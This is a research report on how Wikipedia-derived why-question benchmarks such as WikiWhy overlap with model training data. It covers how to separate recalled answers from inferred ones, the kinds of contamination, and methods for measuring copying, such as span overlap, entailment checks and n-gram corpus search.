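# Contamination of Wikipedia-based why-question benchmarks, and how to tell recall from inference

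## Why-questions, Wikipedia and what counts as contamination

A why-question benchmark is a set of questions about why something happened, each with a reference answer. Researchers use it to test whether a language model can explain causes. Language models learn by predicting text from large collections of writing, their training data, and nearly all of those collections contain Wikipedia. Some why-question benchmarks also take their questions and answers from Wikipedia. Their test material then overlaps with the training data, which researchers call contamination. Contamination makes a good score hard to interpret, because the model may have worked out the cause or only reproduced a sentence from its training data.

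*WIKIWHY* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the best-known benchmark of this type, includes an item on why Don Felder, a guitarist in the Eagles, had doubts about the song "Hotel California". (The item dates the song to 1997; it came out in 1977.) The reference answer is that the song was longer than the songs radio stations generally played. Wikipedia's article on the song gives the same reason in almost the same words. It says that Felder had doubts and the record company hesitated because the song ran for more than six minutes, a length that "far exceeded that of the songs generally played" on the radio. Read strictly, the article may give the length as the company's reason and not Felder's, but the item attributes it to Felder.

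A model could produce this answer by recall, if its training data included the sentence or a page that repeats it. It could also infer the answer from other facts without having seen the explanation: the recording lasts over six minutes, most songs on the radio run for three or four, and a musician who wants airplay will worry about the difference. Inference also relies on memory, since the model has to know the running time. The difference is whether the answer itself was in the training data, which can't be determined from the answer's wording.

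### What a why-question asks for

A why-question states an effect and asks for its cause. Ho and colleagues write this formally. Let *E* be a clause stating the effect and *C* a clause stating the cause. The question is then "Why is it the case that *E*?", and the correct answer is *C*. They add a rationale, a set of intermediate statements *S*₁ to *S*ₖ that explain how the cause leads to the effect:

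*C* ∧ *S*₁ ∧ *S*₂ ∧ … ∧ *S*ₖ ⊢ *E*

The formula means that the effect follows from the cause and all the intermediate statements taken together. The rationale for the Felder item has three statements: most songs last three to four minutes, "Hotel California" lasts over six, and people would not want to hear one song on the radio for that long. This example doesn't quite fit the formula, because none of the three statements mentions Felder and the reader has to assume that a songwriter cares whether people will listen.

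Researchers can put such a question to a model open-book, with access to the source text, or closed-book, without it. The open-book task is mostly lookup. When Ho and colleagues ran a standard keyword search over the Wikipedia articles behind their questions, the top result was the right passage 81% of the time, and they called this high performance unsurprising. Recall becomes a concern in the closed-book setting, because a model can use what it remembers of the article in place of the text.

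One argument for testing reasoning with why-questions is that questions with "who", "what", "when" and "where" ask for standalone facts, and simple pattern-matching programs answer many of them well. Ho and colleagues compare asking where the Tigris and Euphrates meet with asking why precipitation is declining in their basin. The answer to the second question, climate change, links a cause to an effect, and one can then ask how climate change reduces precipitation there.

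Whether a question demands reasoning depends less on the word "why" than on what people have already written down. If a text contains "*E* because *C*", then "Why *E*?" is a factual question in another form, and a model can recall the answer as it would a song's running time. This report calls such questions verbatim answerable, meaning that copying or lightly rewording the source answers them. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026), a newer dataset, includes a different kind of question, which asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. One acceptable answer is that An was born in 2003 and Choi took office in 1979. Probably nobody had written that explanation down, so a model has to find the two dates and combine them with the rule that people cannot vote before they are born.

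Ho and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They treated the rationale as the real test because they thought a model was unlikely to have memorised it. When GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was asked for explanations and only restated that one thing led to the other, they suggested that it might have memorised the fact. Recall is therefore a much greater concern for the answers than for the rationales.

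### Three kinds of contamination

Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, distinguish three kinds of contamination, depending on whether the model was trained on the annotators' guidelines, the raw text or the annotations.

Guideline contamination occurs when the training data include the annotators' instructions. The crowdworkers who wrote the WikiWhy questions followed a form with directions to turn the effect into the question and the cause into the answer. Its worked example was Heath Ledger's death from a drug overdose. Ho and colleagues reproduce the form in their paper. A model trained on that paper might learn that the expected answer is a short clause naming a cause, but the form contains nothing about Felder.

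Annotation contamination occurs when the benchmark's own questions and answers are in the training data. Ho and colleagues print the Felder item's cause, effect and rationale as an example in their appendix, so any model trained on the paper has been trained on the item. Sainz and colleagues consider this kind of contamination the most harmful. If the exposed items belong to the test portion of the benchmark, the experiment is void. If they belong to the training or development portions, models built with those portions can still be compared fairly with each other, but nobody can claim that the model did the task with few or no examples.

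Raw text contamination, or source contamination, occurs when the training data contain the text behind the benchmark without the labels that annotators added. Here that means only the Wikipedia article on "Hotel California". In many benchmarks this gives a model a modest advantage. Sainz and colleagues give the example of MultiCoNER 2, a dataset for finding and classifying names in text. Training on Wikipedia with its link markup gives a model some help in finding where each name begins and ends, which is one part of the task. With a why-question drawn from a causal sentence, the raw text contains the whole answer. Even if a benchmark's builders keep their test items off the internet and a developer deletes them from the training data, the answer will remain in the Wikipedia text the model trains on.

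*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks as possibly contaminated. In every overlap that OpenAI's researchers inspected by hand, the source passage was in the training data but the question-answer pair was not. They judged that the model gained "only background information" and could not memorise the answer to a specific question. That is fairly reasonable for reading comprehension, where the tester supplies the passage anyway and having seen it in training adds little. It does not apply to a closed-book question about Felder's doubts, because the background information contains the answer.

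Other researchers make a similar distinction in different terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) separates benchmark inputs that appear in a large web corpus from inputs that appear together with their labels. Its lowest and highest rates of input contamination both came from QNLI, a benchmark built from Wikipedia in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The researchers counted sentences and questions separately, and the rates probably differed because the sentences were already common on the web while the questions were new. For *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), researchers tested the distinction by training one small model on an ordinary corpus, another on the same corpus plus the benchmark texts, and a third on the corpus plus the texts, the test prompts and the correct answers. With items like Felder's,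 the last two models would perform more similarly, since the text already includes the answer.

### Why Wikipedia is the hard case

In *Evaluations Using Wikipedia without Data Contamination* (2024), Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face and Isaac Johnson of the Wikimedia Foundation argue that the field uses Wikipedia both to train models and to test them. Benchmarks for question answering (SQuAD), fact-checking (FEVER) and factual errors in generated text (FActScore) all draw on it. Model developers often train on it directly. Those who leave it out will probably include it anyway, because it makes up a substantial part of Common Crawl, the huge web archive that many of them use. When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot check whether Wikipedia was included.

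They also cite a finding that models make up more facts about subjects without a Wikipedia page. This fits their argument but does not prove it, since such subjects tend to be obscure elsewhere too. They conclude that an evaluation is not meaningful when its data were in training, which is a stronger claim than the evidence on the effects of contamination supports.

In a longer review, *Wikimedia data for AI*, Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024) similarly conclude that many datasets derived from Wikimedia content are in the pre-training data of many models, so they do not accurately test whether a model can generalise to new examples. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers had already dropped four Wikipedia benchmarks of next-word prediction from their planned GPT-3 results because the benchmarks were almost entirely in the training data.

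Filtering the training data may not solve the problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes scanning all the models' training data against 208 benchmarks. The developers split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and an optional passage, and scored each document by how much of an item it copied. For the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, they removed documents scoring 0.85 or higher. They acknowledge that the method misses paraphrased and translated items. A Wikipedia article does not contain the benchmark question, so a filter built to catch copied items may well leave it in place. Few developers would want to remove the article anyway. Johnson and colleagues note that developers value Wikipedia as long, well-written text and often give it extra weight in training.

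### The claim in five steps

Toroghi and colleagues bring these points to bear on WikiWhy. Most of its questions, they write, have answers that one can extract or paraphrase from Wikipedia, which raises the risk that models rely on memorisation instead of reasoning. They give no count to support "most", and they ran their experiments on their own dataset, not on WikiWhy. As a claim about scores, the criticism has five parts:

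1. The answer is in the source text.
2. The source text was in the model's training data.
3. The model remembers it.
4. The model uses that memory when it answers.
5. The score is therefore higher than the model's inference alone would earn.

Each step needs its own evidence, because a step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. Two of the steps are easier to check than the rest. Comparing answers with articles can establish whether the source contains the answer, and training records can establish whether the article was in the training data. Developers of open models publish these records, but other developers mostly do not.

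A model trained on a text may not remember it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into the training data of small models and compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on held-back ones. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), inserting questions four times raised accuracy 20 percentage points above that on the held-back questions. But the effect faded with more training. The Chinchilla scaling law, a common rule of thumb, recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and five times that amount of clean text was enough for a small model to forget even questions it had seen 144 times. Many modern models are trained on far more than that. Still, the effect was strongest for examples that recurred throughout training, as facts about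 a famous song presumably do, since they appear in Wikipedia, its many copies and the music press.

The WikiWhy results hint that GPT-3 had not memorized most of the answers. Human judges accepted 14% of the explanations it wrote from the question alone, and 38.7% when other programs first found the article and extracted an answer. If GPT-3 had memorized the answers, the article should have helped less. The results are weak evidence about current systems, because the test used 50 items per setting and a model that is now six years old, and the judges graded explanations.

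A model also does not always use what it remembers. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled test items, and then trained it further on the task itself. They measured memorisation as how much better the model filled in the labels of items it had seen than of items it had not, and exploitation as how much better it did on the seen items in the final task. In one run memorisation reached 15% while exploitation stayed below 1%. When they inserted the items early in training, however, exploitation rose as high as 17% and exceeded measured memorisation, so a poor result on a memory test does not rule out that contamination improved a model's score. They tested classification, with a further round of training between the model's exposure to the items and the test. Closed-book why-questions have no such intermediate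 stage, so a model may reproduce a remembered answer more easily.

Evidence on whether contamination raises scores is mixed. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, was contaminated, with virtually no effect on performance. Their method compares the apparently clean items with the whole set. But if the model trained on all of Wikipedia, it also trained on the articles behind the "clean" items, so the difference would be near zero whether or not recall helped. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded duplicates of benchmark items raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 percentage points while a control benchmark stayed flat. Contamination can evidently raise scores even without the exact wording,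 though this study used duplicates of test items, not encyclopedia articles that happen to contain the answers.

A model that demonstrably recalls the reason for Felder's doubts might have inferred it anyway, since it takes few steps to get from a song's six-minute length to the songwriter's doubts. If so, recall adds nothing to the model's score on that item. Inflation is only the part of a score that would disappear if the model could not recall answers from the source. To measure inflation, a tester has to estimate how the same model would do on equally hard questions whose answers it had never seen.

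## Tracing the answers to their source: how WikiWhy was built

Ho and colleagues built WikiWhy from Wikipedia sentences that stated a cause, and paid crowdworkers to turn them into questions and answers. They then paid crowdworkers to write rationales, most of which were not in Wikipedia. An auditor checking what came from Wikipedia therefore has to trace the question-answer pairs and the rationales separately.

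### From a causal sentence to a question

Ho and colleagues started with a copy of the whole English Wikipedia dated 23 May 2022. The date matters for tests of recall because training data that ended earlier may lack some of the source sentences, while training data that includes a later copy probably contains nearly all of them.

WikiWhy uses only "Good Articles", which Wikipedia's editors have nominated and reviewed against standards that include verifiability and neutrality. This was meant to avoid testing models on misinformation or opinion, but it may also have made the answers easier to recall. A verifiable claim has a source, so the reason given in a Good Article has usually appeared in at least one other text, such as a news story, which may also be in the training data.

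Next they looked for passages containing any of seven causal keywords: "because", "due to", "therefore", "consequently", "resulted in", "resulting in" and "as a result". They left out "since" and "as", which are very common but often aren't causal. They write that a keyword guarantees a cause-and-effect relation, but they also call the filter "a very simple heuristic" and gave workers a button to skip passages without such a relation.

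Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions. Each worker saw a randomly chosen passage with the keyword highlighted and a link to the full article. The worker wrote the cause and the effect, then turned the effect into a why-question and used the cause as its answer. The paper's screenshot of the task form shows a passage about Chrissie Watts, a character in the British soap opera *EastEnders*. The passage includes a newspaper critic's view that the show was improving "mainly because" of her, so restricting the dataset to neutral articles did not keep out every opinion.

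Ho and colleagues used people for this stage partly because they wanted questions that would make sense without the passage. Nobody can answer "Why was the river diverted?" without knowing which river, so workers had to add names, places and dates. These details make closed-book testing possible, but they may also make recall easier, since the full names of a person and a film give a model a strong cue to the question's source sentence.

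In the next stage, workers received a cause and an effect and wrote the rationale, one statement per box. The instructions told them not to simply restate that the cause led to the effect. Workers could see the original passage and follow a link to the article, and Ho and colleagues encouraged them to use facts about the topic as well as common sense. A tip on the form suggested searching online if they were unsure of the answer.

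The researchers capped new workers at 20 questions or 10 rationales until someone had checked their work by hand. Undergraduates then reviewed some of the rationales and corrected small errors, and the items they reviewed became the development and test sets. The rationale form included a warning that workers could be blocked for submitting "inappropriately copied text". The question form had no such warning, which is reasonable, since workers were supposed to extract a cause from the passage and could do so by copying it word for word.

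The finished dataset has 9,406 items on 11 topics, divided into 7,397 for training, 1,004 for development and 1,005 for testing. The rationales contain 14,238 statements, an average of 1.51 per item, and only 36% of items have more than one.

### One item from passage to rationale

Ho and colleagues include a screenshot of the rationale form filled in for an item about the 2014 film *The Fault in Our Stars*. According to Wikipedia's article on the film, Stephen Chbosky, who directed *The Perks of Being a Wallflower*, was in talks to direct it but "turned it down because of its similarity to *Perks*". The screenshot doesn't show the question, but its content follows from WikiWhy's definition of a question.

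| Part of the item | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Stephen Chbosky turned down the opportunity to direct *The Fault in Our Stars* | Wikipedia, with names filled in |
| Question | Why did Stephen Chbosky turn down the opportunity to direct *The Fault in Our Stars*? | The effect, rephrased |
| Cause, which is also the answer | The similarity between *The Fault in Our Stars* and *Perks of Being a Wallflower* | Wikipedia, with names filled in |
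| First statement of the rationale | Directing both films could have endangered his Academy Award nomination for *Perks* | Newly written |
| Second statement of the rationale | Two similar films would make him look like a one-trick pony | Newly written |

The cause and effect match Wikipedia's sentence, except that fuller names replace the pronouns and a short title. A model that has memorized the sentence can answer by repeating its ending. A model that has never seen it might guess the answer from Chbosky's earlier film, but being busy or disliking the script would be equally plausible reasons. A correct closed-book answer is therefore stronger evidence of recall here than for the question about Don Felder and "Hotel California", where the reason for his doubts is fairly easy to infer from the song's length.

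Neither statement in the rationale appears in the film's article. The first is also wrong, because *Perks* received no Academy Award nominations. The reference rationale is one worker's guess about the director's motives, and a well-informed model could reasonably produce a different one.

Some rationales do overlap with the source. One of the three statements in the Felder rationale says that "Hotel California" lasts over six minutes, and Wikipedia gives that fact in the same sentence as the answer. Other workers seem to have looked nothing up. One item asks why the Hupa, a Native American people of northern California, had few interactions with early European explorers. The answer is that their homeland was isolated. The rationale explains that "bodies of water or mountains" separated it from other places, which suggests that the worker hadn't checked which it was.

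### What the rationale has to prove

Ho and colleagues describe two ways the statements of a rationale can satisfy the formula *C* ∧ *S*₁ ∧ … ∧ *S*ₖ ⊢ *E*.

In a chain, each statement leads to the next. For example, calcium metal reacts exothermically with water and acids, exothermic reactions release heat, intense heat damages tissue, and so calcium metal is toxic. In a set, the statements support the conclusion without leading to one another. In one item, the Soviet Union made little use of its merchant fleet under Stalin because it traded mostly with its Eastern Bloc neighbours. The rationale adds that land connects those countries, merchant fleets trade by sea, and traders prefer more direct routes. The reader must combine these statements to reach the effect.

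The Chbosky rationale has a looser structure. Its two statements are separate motives, and either could explain his decision alone, so deleting one would only make the explanation less complete. Ho and colleagues treat the set as a catch-all category, so the item fits their format. But ⊢ normally stands for strict logical consequence, and many of these rationales only make the effect plausible. A tester therefore can't check them mechanically and needs a judge to decide whether an explanation is good enough.

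### Three tasks and GPT-3's results

Ho and colleagues defined three tasks using the same notation:

- **Question answering:** the model receives the question and produces the cause, *C*.
- **Explanation only:** the model receives *C* and the effect, *E*, and produces the rationale, *S*₁ to *S*ₖ.
- **Answer and explanation:** the model receives the question and produces both *C* and the rationale.

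WikiWhy tested question answering only as an open-book task, using a retriever to find the passage and a reader to extract the answer. The retriever searched only passages from the articles that workers had seen, a much smaller collection than all of Wikipedia. BM25, a keyword search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, put the right passage first 81% of the time. Dense Passage Retriever, a neural system that compares numerical representations of the question and passage, did so 34% of the time. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the neural system, whose question encoder was trained on a different dataset. Still, one would expect keyword search to do well if the questions kept much of their passages' wording.

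WikiWhy does not report how often models answer correctly closed-book. That is the score recall would inflate most directly, and without a reported score, the original experiments provide no baseline for measuring the inflation.

For the explanation tasks, GPT-3 wrote the rationale from a prompt containing a few worked examples. A panel of three undergraduates judged 50 randomly chosen items in each setting and marked an explanation correct only if it was complete and satisfying.

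| What GPT-3 received | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|
| The effect and the true cause | 66% |
| The question, and an answer supplied by a retriever and reader | 38.7% |
| The question alone | 14% |

These samples are small. Treating each result as a simple proportion of 50 items gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 52–78%, 26–53% and 7–26%. The order of the three settings is fairly secure, but the sizes of the gaps between them are uncertain.

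GPT-3 and GPT-2 had real difficulty explaining the link between a known cause and its effect. The 66% was GPT-3's best result with the cause supplied, and it fell to 48.1% when the researchers made the model's choice of words more random. GPT-2, an older and smaller model trained on WikiWhy's own training items, reached 10%. Even in GPT-3's best setting, the judges preferred the worker's rationale 58% of the time and GPT-3's only 8%.

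The paper's abstract reports 38.7% for GPT-3 in the "end-to-end answer & explain condition", but GPT-3 wrote only the explanations in that condition. BM25 found the passage, and a reader model called Fusion-in-Decoder produced the answer. When GPT-3 both answered and explained unaided, it scored 14%. Ho and colleagues also call this unaided setting "end-to-end" elsewhere in the paper, so readers can easily mistake 38.7% for GPT-3's closed-book score, though it is nearly three times as high.

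### What the 14% says about recall

GPT-3's low score from the question alone suggests that it had not memorised most of the answers. As a rough estimate, if the judges accepted 66% of explanations that began from the right cause and none that began from a wrong one, a 14% success rate would mean that GPT-3 had the right cause for about 21% of questions (0.14 ÷ 0.66). The same calculation gives about 59% for the answers from the retriever and reader.

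Both assumptions are crude. The 21% estimate is too high if the judges accepted some explanations that began from a different but plausible cause, and too low if producing an answer and an explanation together made the explanations worse. Still, GPT-3 probably failed to produce the right cause for most questions, and it may have inferred some of the right causes it did produce. Its score was 14%, so recall can have added at most 14 percentage points.

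Ho and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in their 2022 preprint. Judges rated 72% of the explanations generated from the question alone as logically valid but only 14% as correct, so the researchers inferred that much of the difficulty lay in finding the correct answer. In the version published in 2023, they replaced this inference with a comment that models handle short logical steps more easily. The original interpretation seems better, since giving the same model an answer from the article raised the success rate to 38.7%.

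This is evidence against assuming that one 2022 model relied on recall. GPT-3 may still have memorized some of the sentences, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it for a particular prompt.

### How far the criticism goes

Toroghi and colleagues criticize WikiWhy in three places, with varying strength. They claim that most of the answers can be extracted or paraphrased from Wikipedia. In a footnote, they allow that some questions require common sense but say that most "can be answered verbatim". When they explain how they built their own dataset, they say that the answers are "often" available in this way and that WikiWhy therefore mainly tests retrieval.

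Most WikiWhy answers probably copy or reword a statement in the source passage, though this is an inference from how the dataset was built, not a count. Every question began as a passage with a causal keyword, and workers were asked to extract the cause. Exceptions would come mainly from workers who combined several sentences, added outside information or misread the passage. It is unclear from this process how many answers are exact copies and how many are rewordings, or how heavily workers reworded them.

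The evidence that models rely on memory is weaker. Toroghi and colleagues cite two papers about language models in general, neither of which is about WikiWhy. One of them, *The Reversal Curse* (2024), complicates the criticism. It finds that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A why-question gives the effect and asks for the cause. Sentences with "because" or "due to" also usually put the effect first, but sentences with "therefore", "consequently" or "resulted in" put the cause first. If the finding extends to causal sentences, a model may have trouble recalling a cause that Wikipedia states before its effect, even when the answer appears there word for word.

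An auditor could test whether models are recalling WikiWhy's source sentences by sorting its items by the causal keyword in each source passage, which the dataset includes. If accuracy were much higher for "because" than for "resulted in" on questions of similar difficulty, that would suggest recall. Ho and colleagues do not report how many items came from each keyword.

Ho and colleagues also designed WikiWhy so that the rationale, not the answer, would test understanding, which is one reply to the criticism. In the explanation-only task, the prompt already contains the cause, so a model gains nothing by remembering it. Toroghi and colleagues do not discuss the rationales, and the WikiWhy item they print, about an evacuation in northeastern China because of typhoon flooding, includes only the question and the answer. Their description of WikiWhy as mainly a retrieval test is fair for the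 question-answering task but wrong for the explanation-only task.

The reply is weaker for the answer-and-explanation task, because a good explanation must start from the right cause. If GPT-3 remembered every cause in WikiWhy, its success rate could rise from 14% to about 66% without any improvement in its ability to explain. New rationales therefore do not protect this task from recall, even when no rationale was in the training data.

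The rationales also vary in how much understanding they require. One item asks why New York City kept deferring plans for the Second Avenue Subway, and the answer is "Lack of funds". The rationale is that contractors complete construction and need to be compensated, which a model could write with very little understanding. Other rationales rely on textbook facts, such as exothermic reactions releasing heat, that probably appear many times in any large model's training data.

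Remembering general facts like these does not defeat the purpose of the test, since inference has to start from something. Recall becomes a problem when the source text also links the particular cause to its effect, and the Felder rationale suggests that this sometimes happens. Finding out how often would require comparing rationales with their articles. On current evidence, the explanation-only task in WikiWhy is the least exposed to source contamination, and closed-book question answering is the most exposed.

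### What the split release protects

When Ho and colleagues released WikiWhy in February 2023, they put its columns in separate files in case the dataset ended up in training data by accident, as they explain on its public code page. They hoped that separating the inputs from the output labels would preserve its value as a benchmark. A short script rejoins the files for anyone who wants to run the tests.

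The split makes annotation contamination less harmful. If a developer's web crawler collects the questions as one document and the answers as another, the training data does not place each question beside its answer, and a model would have to match items across two long files to connect them. The split is most useful for the rationales, because most of them exist only in the dataset and its copies.

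It can't do the same for the answers, which remain in Wikipedia. For example, the sentence about Chbosky gives both his decision and his reason.

Later datasets can also undo the separation. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used WikiWhy to build *CHECKWHY*, a test in which a model checks causal claims against evidence. They started with all 9,406 items and used a parser to remove those with a grammatically incomplete cause or effect, leaving 7,403. GPT-4 then combined each cause and effect into a single claim, and human annotators checked that the claim kept all the details of both. After further filtering, the public dataset has 6,532 sets of examples built on these claims. Training on this dataset would give a model the questions' effects and their answers in the same sentences, regardless of what Ho and colleagues did with their own files.

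### Results from later models

No later model appears to have a published score on WikiWhy's own three tasks, though some results may be reported only within larger evaluations. This is a little surprising, because Toroghi and colleagues describe WikiWhy as widely used to evaluate language models.

CheckWhy is the nearest substitute, but its task is quite different. A model receives a causal claim and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Si and colleagues found that GPT-4 was right 49.6% of the time and ChatGPT 37.8%. BERT, a much smaller model that they trained on CheckWhy examples, reached 73.3%.

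These scores do not measure how well GPT-4 would answer or explain WikiWhy's questions. The correct label depends on the evidence supplied with the claim, even when that evidence contradicts what actually happened. To create refuting evidence, Si and colleagues had GPT-4 reason from the original cause to the opposite of the actual effect. A model that remembered the true relation from Wikipedia could therefore wrongly choose "supports", which would lower its score. Si and colleagues suggest that conflicts between a model's knowledge and the generated evidence may explain some of the poor results.

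## Measuring how many answers can be copied from the source

The way Ho and colleagues built WikiWhy suggests that most of its answers copy or reword a passage from Wikipedia, but a count would be better evidence, and nobody appears to have published one. Every item includes the passage behind its question, so an auditor can compare each answer with its passage. Toroghi and colleagues treat extracting an answer and paraphrasing one as a single category. An auditor should count them separately, because a program can find exact copies, but a person has to judge whether a reworded answer gives the same reason as the passage.

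### Four labels for an answer

The auditor compares each reference answer with its passage and chooses one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Test | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single span | The passage contains the answer as one unbroken run of words | The longest shared span covers the whole answer | A short answer such as "lack of funds" matches a sentence about something else |
| Rewording | The answer restates one statement from the passage | Most of its content words are in the passage, and one statement entails it | Synonyms lower the word count, and shared names raise it |
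| Combination | The answer needs two or more statements from the passage | The whole passage entails it, but no single statement does | A pronoun makes one statement look like two |
| Not stated | The passage doesn't give the answer | The passage does not entail it | The reason is elsewhere in the article |

Questions whose answers are single spans or rewordings are verbatim answerable.

The easiest test uses the longest shared span, which is the longest run of consecutive words found in both the answer and the passage. The auditor ignores capitals and punctuation and divides the length of the span by the length of the answer. A result of 100% means the whole answer appears in the passage as one continuous span. A lower result is hard to interpret, because changing one word in the middle of a copied sentence can halve it.

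Counting content words is a looser test. The auditor drops words such as "the" and "of" and calculates what share of the rest occur anywhere in the passage. The result doesn't depend on word order, but it also doesn't reflect how the words relate to each other. For example, one CommonWhy question is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah. Articles about the two people would probably contain nearly every content word of the answer, including both dates, without either article giving the explanation.

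In an entailment check, a person or a model reads a text and decides whether a second statement follows from it. For a why-question, that statement has to be the full causal claim, "*E* because *C*", and not the cause alone. For example, Wikipedia's article on "Hotel California" plainly entails that the song lasts over six minutes, but it is debatable whether the article gives this as Don Felder's reason for doubting the song. To tell whether an answer rewords one sentence or combines several, the auditor replaces pronouns with names and runs the check on each sentence alone before trying the whole passage.

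A model can do most of this work, but the auditor needs to know how often it is wrong. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes a similar check of a model that judged whether pairs of programming problems were equivalent. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared their labels with the model's. The model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates, but it missed 30.4% of the true duplicates in one category. A model with similar error rates would undercount reworded answers.

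Human reviewers should therefore independently label a random sample. With 400 items, the margin of error is about five percentage points, which is enough to test the claim that "most" answers can be copied verbatim, unless the true share is close to half. For answers marked "not stated", reviewers should also read the rest of the article, since WikiWhy's workers had a link to it.

Reviewers will need a rule for cases where the cause is in one sentence and the effect is in the next. *A Survey on Why-Type Question Answering Systems* (2019) gives an example in which one sentence describes an earthquake setting water in motion and the next begins "This causes" and names a tsunami. The cause is a single span, even though the effect is in another sentence. It seems sensible to label answers by where the cause appears and to reserve "combination" for causes spread over several statements.

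### Working the measures by hand

The tests can give very different results for the same item, as with the WikiWhy item about the director Stephen Chbosky. The reference answer is "The similarity between The Fault in Our Stars and Perks of Being a Wallflower". The passage says he turned the film down "because of its similarity to Perks".

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Longest shared span | 5 of 14 words (36%) |
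| Content words that occur in the passage | 5 of 5 |
| Content words that occur in the causal sentence | 3 of 5 |
| The same, leaving out words already in the question | 3 of 3 |

"The Fault in Our Stars" and "Perks of Being a Wallflower" tie for the longest span. Both are titles, and neither includes "similarity", the only word that gives the reason. The 36% score is misleading. It is too low, because most readers would call this answer a copy, and it comes entirely from a title, so a wrong answer that mentioned the film's title would get the same score.

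The answer's content words are "similarity", "fault", "stars", "perks" and "wallflower", and the passage contains all five. The causal sentence lacks "fault" and "stars" because it refers to "the film". Those two words are uninformative because the question already names the film, and excluding them raises the share of the answer's words found in the causal sentence to 100%. A high share doesn't show that the meanings match, since an answer that denied any similarity between the two films would score just as high.

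Under the entailment check, the answer is a rewording because the sentence states the whole causal claim once the auditor replaces "it" and "its" with the film's title. Without that replacement, the sentence would depend on an earlier one to identify the film, and the answer would look like a combination.

WikiWhy's results hint at how common such rewordings are. Ho and colleagues gave several reader models the correct passage and compared their answers with the reference answers. RoBERTa, which answers by copying a span from the passage, scored 0.860 on BERT-f1, a measure of similarity in meaning. Fusion-in-Decoder, which writes its own answer and had been trained on WikiWhy, scored 0.863. The gap was much wider on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. RoBERTa scored 0.246 and Fusion-in-Decoder scored 0.373.

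This pattern is consistent with workers usually keeping the passage's meaning and changing its wording, but it is weak evidence because BERT-f1 scores tend to be high even for bad text. In one setting of the explanation task, GPT-2 scored 0.760 even though judges accepted only 6.4% of its output.

### Searching the training corpus

The labels show whether a passage contains the answer, but not whether a model was trained on that passage or on another page that gives the same reason. If the model's training data is public, an auditor can check this by searching it.

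Counting single words is useless because a large corpus contains almost every word. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the tokens in benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC occurred in training samples of 8.5 billion tokens. Researchers look for sequences instead, often n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) lists some developers' rules. OpenAI flagged a GPT-3 test item if it shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, and a GPT-4 item if it shared 50 consecutive characters. Google flagged a PaLM test item if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data.

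In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for exact strings and used it to index 46 terabytes of web text. The method starts from a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. This sorting groups all copies of a phrase together, so a program can find them without reading the whole corpus. To save space, the index keeps only every 32nd entry, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the program can rebuild the rest. The index is 44% the size of the corpus.

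To test a benchmark item, Xu and colleagues cut it into strings of 50 characters, beginning a new string at each word, and calculate the share that the corpus contains:

η = (strings that occur at least once in the corpus) ÷ (all strings)

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

The Chbosky answer is 78 characters long, including the full stop, and yields five strings. The longest stretch of text it shares with the passage is under 30 characters, so none of the strings match and η is zero. If the corpus contained this passage and nothing else about the film, the answer would count as clean. If the auditor searched for the passage instead of the answer, η would be close to 100% and the same item would count as dirty.

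Published contamination figures for benchmarks built from Wikipedia depend heavily on whether the search is for the source text or the questions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports that C4, a filtered web crawl from April 2019, contained exact matches for 53.6% of the sentences in the QNLI test set but only 1.8% of the questions. Xu and colleagues searched DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte training corpus, for SQuAD's passages, not its questions, and classed 40.1% of a sample of 1,000 as "dirty".

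Exact matching also misses much of the copied text. Only 2.8% of the SQuAD passages were dirty in the Pile, an older corpus that includes a copy of English Wikipedia. Later edits to the articles and differences in formatting may explain the low figure. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports that C4 contained just 3.7% of the test texts in WikiBio, a set of biographies taken from Wikipedia, although Wikipedia is one of the best-represented sites in C4. WikiBio's texts are several sentences long, and a single changed word prevents a match.

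Searching for exact sentences can also miss facts that the source words differently. LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, uses sentences made from templates, with one word blanked out. C4 contained 4.6% and 5.7% of the completed sentences in two parts of the test, and a model could get those items right by reproducing the sentence. C4 presumably states many of the other facts in different words, which these rates don't count.

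*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* ran standard filters on duplicates it had already confirmed. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for one benchmark and 0.6% for another. The duplicates were programming problems, which can share a solution but hardly any wording, so filters would probably catch a larger share of reworded sentences about film directors.

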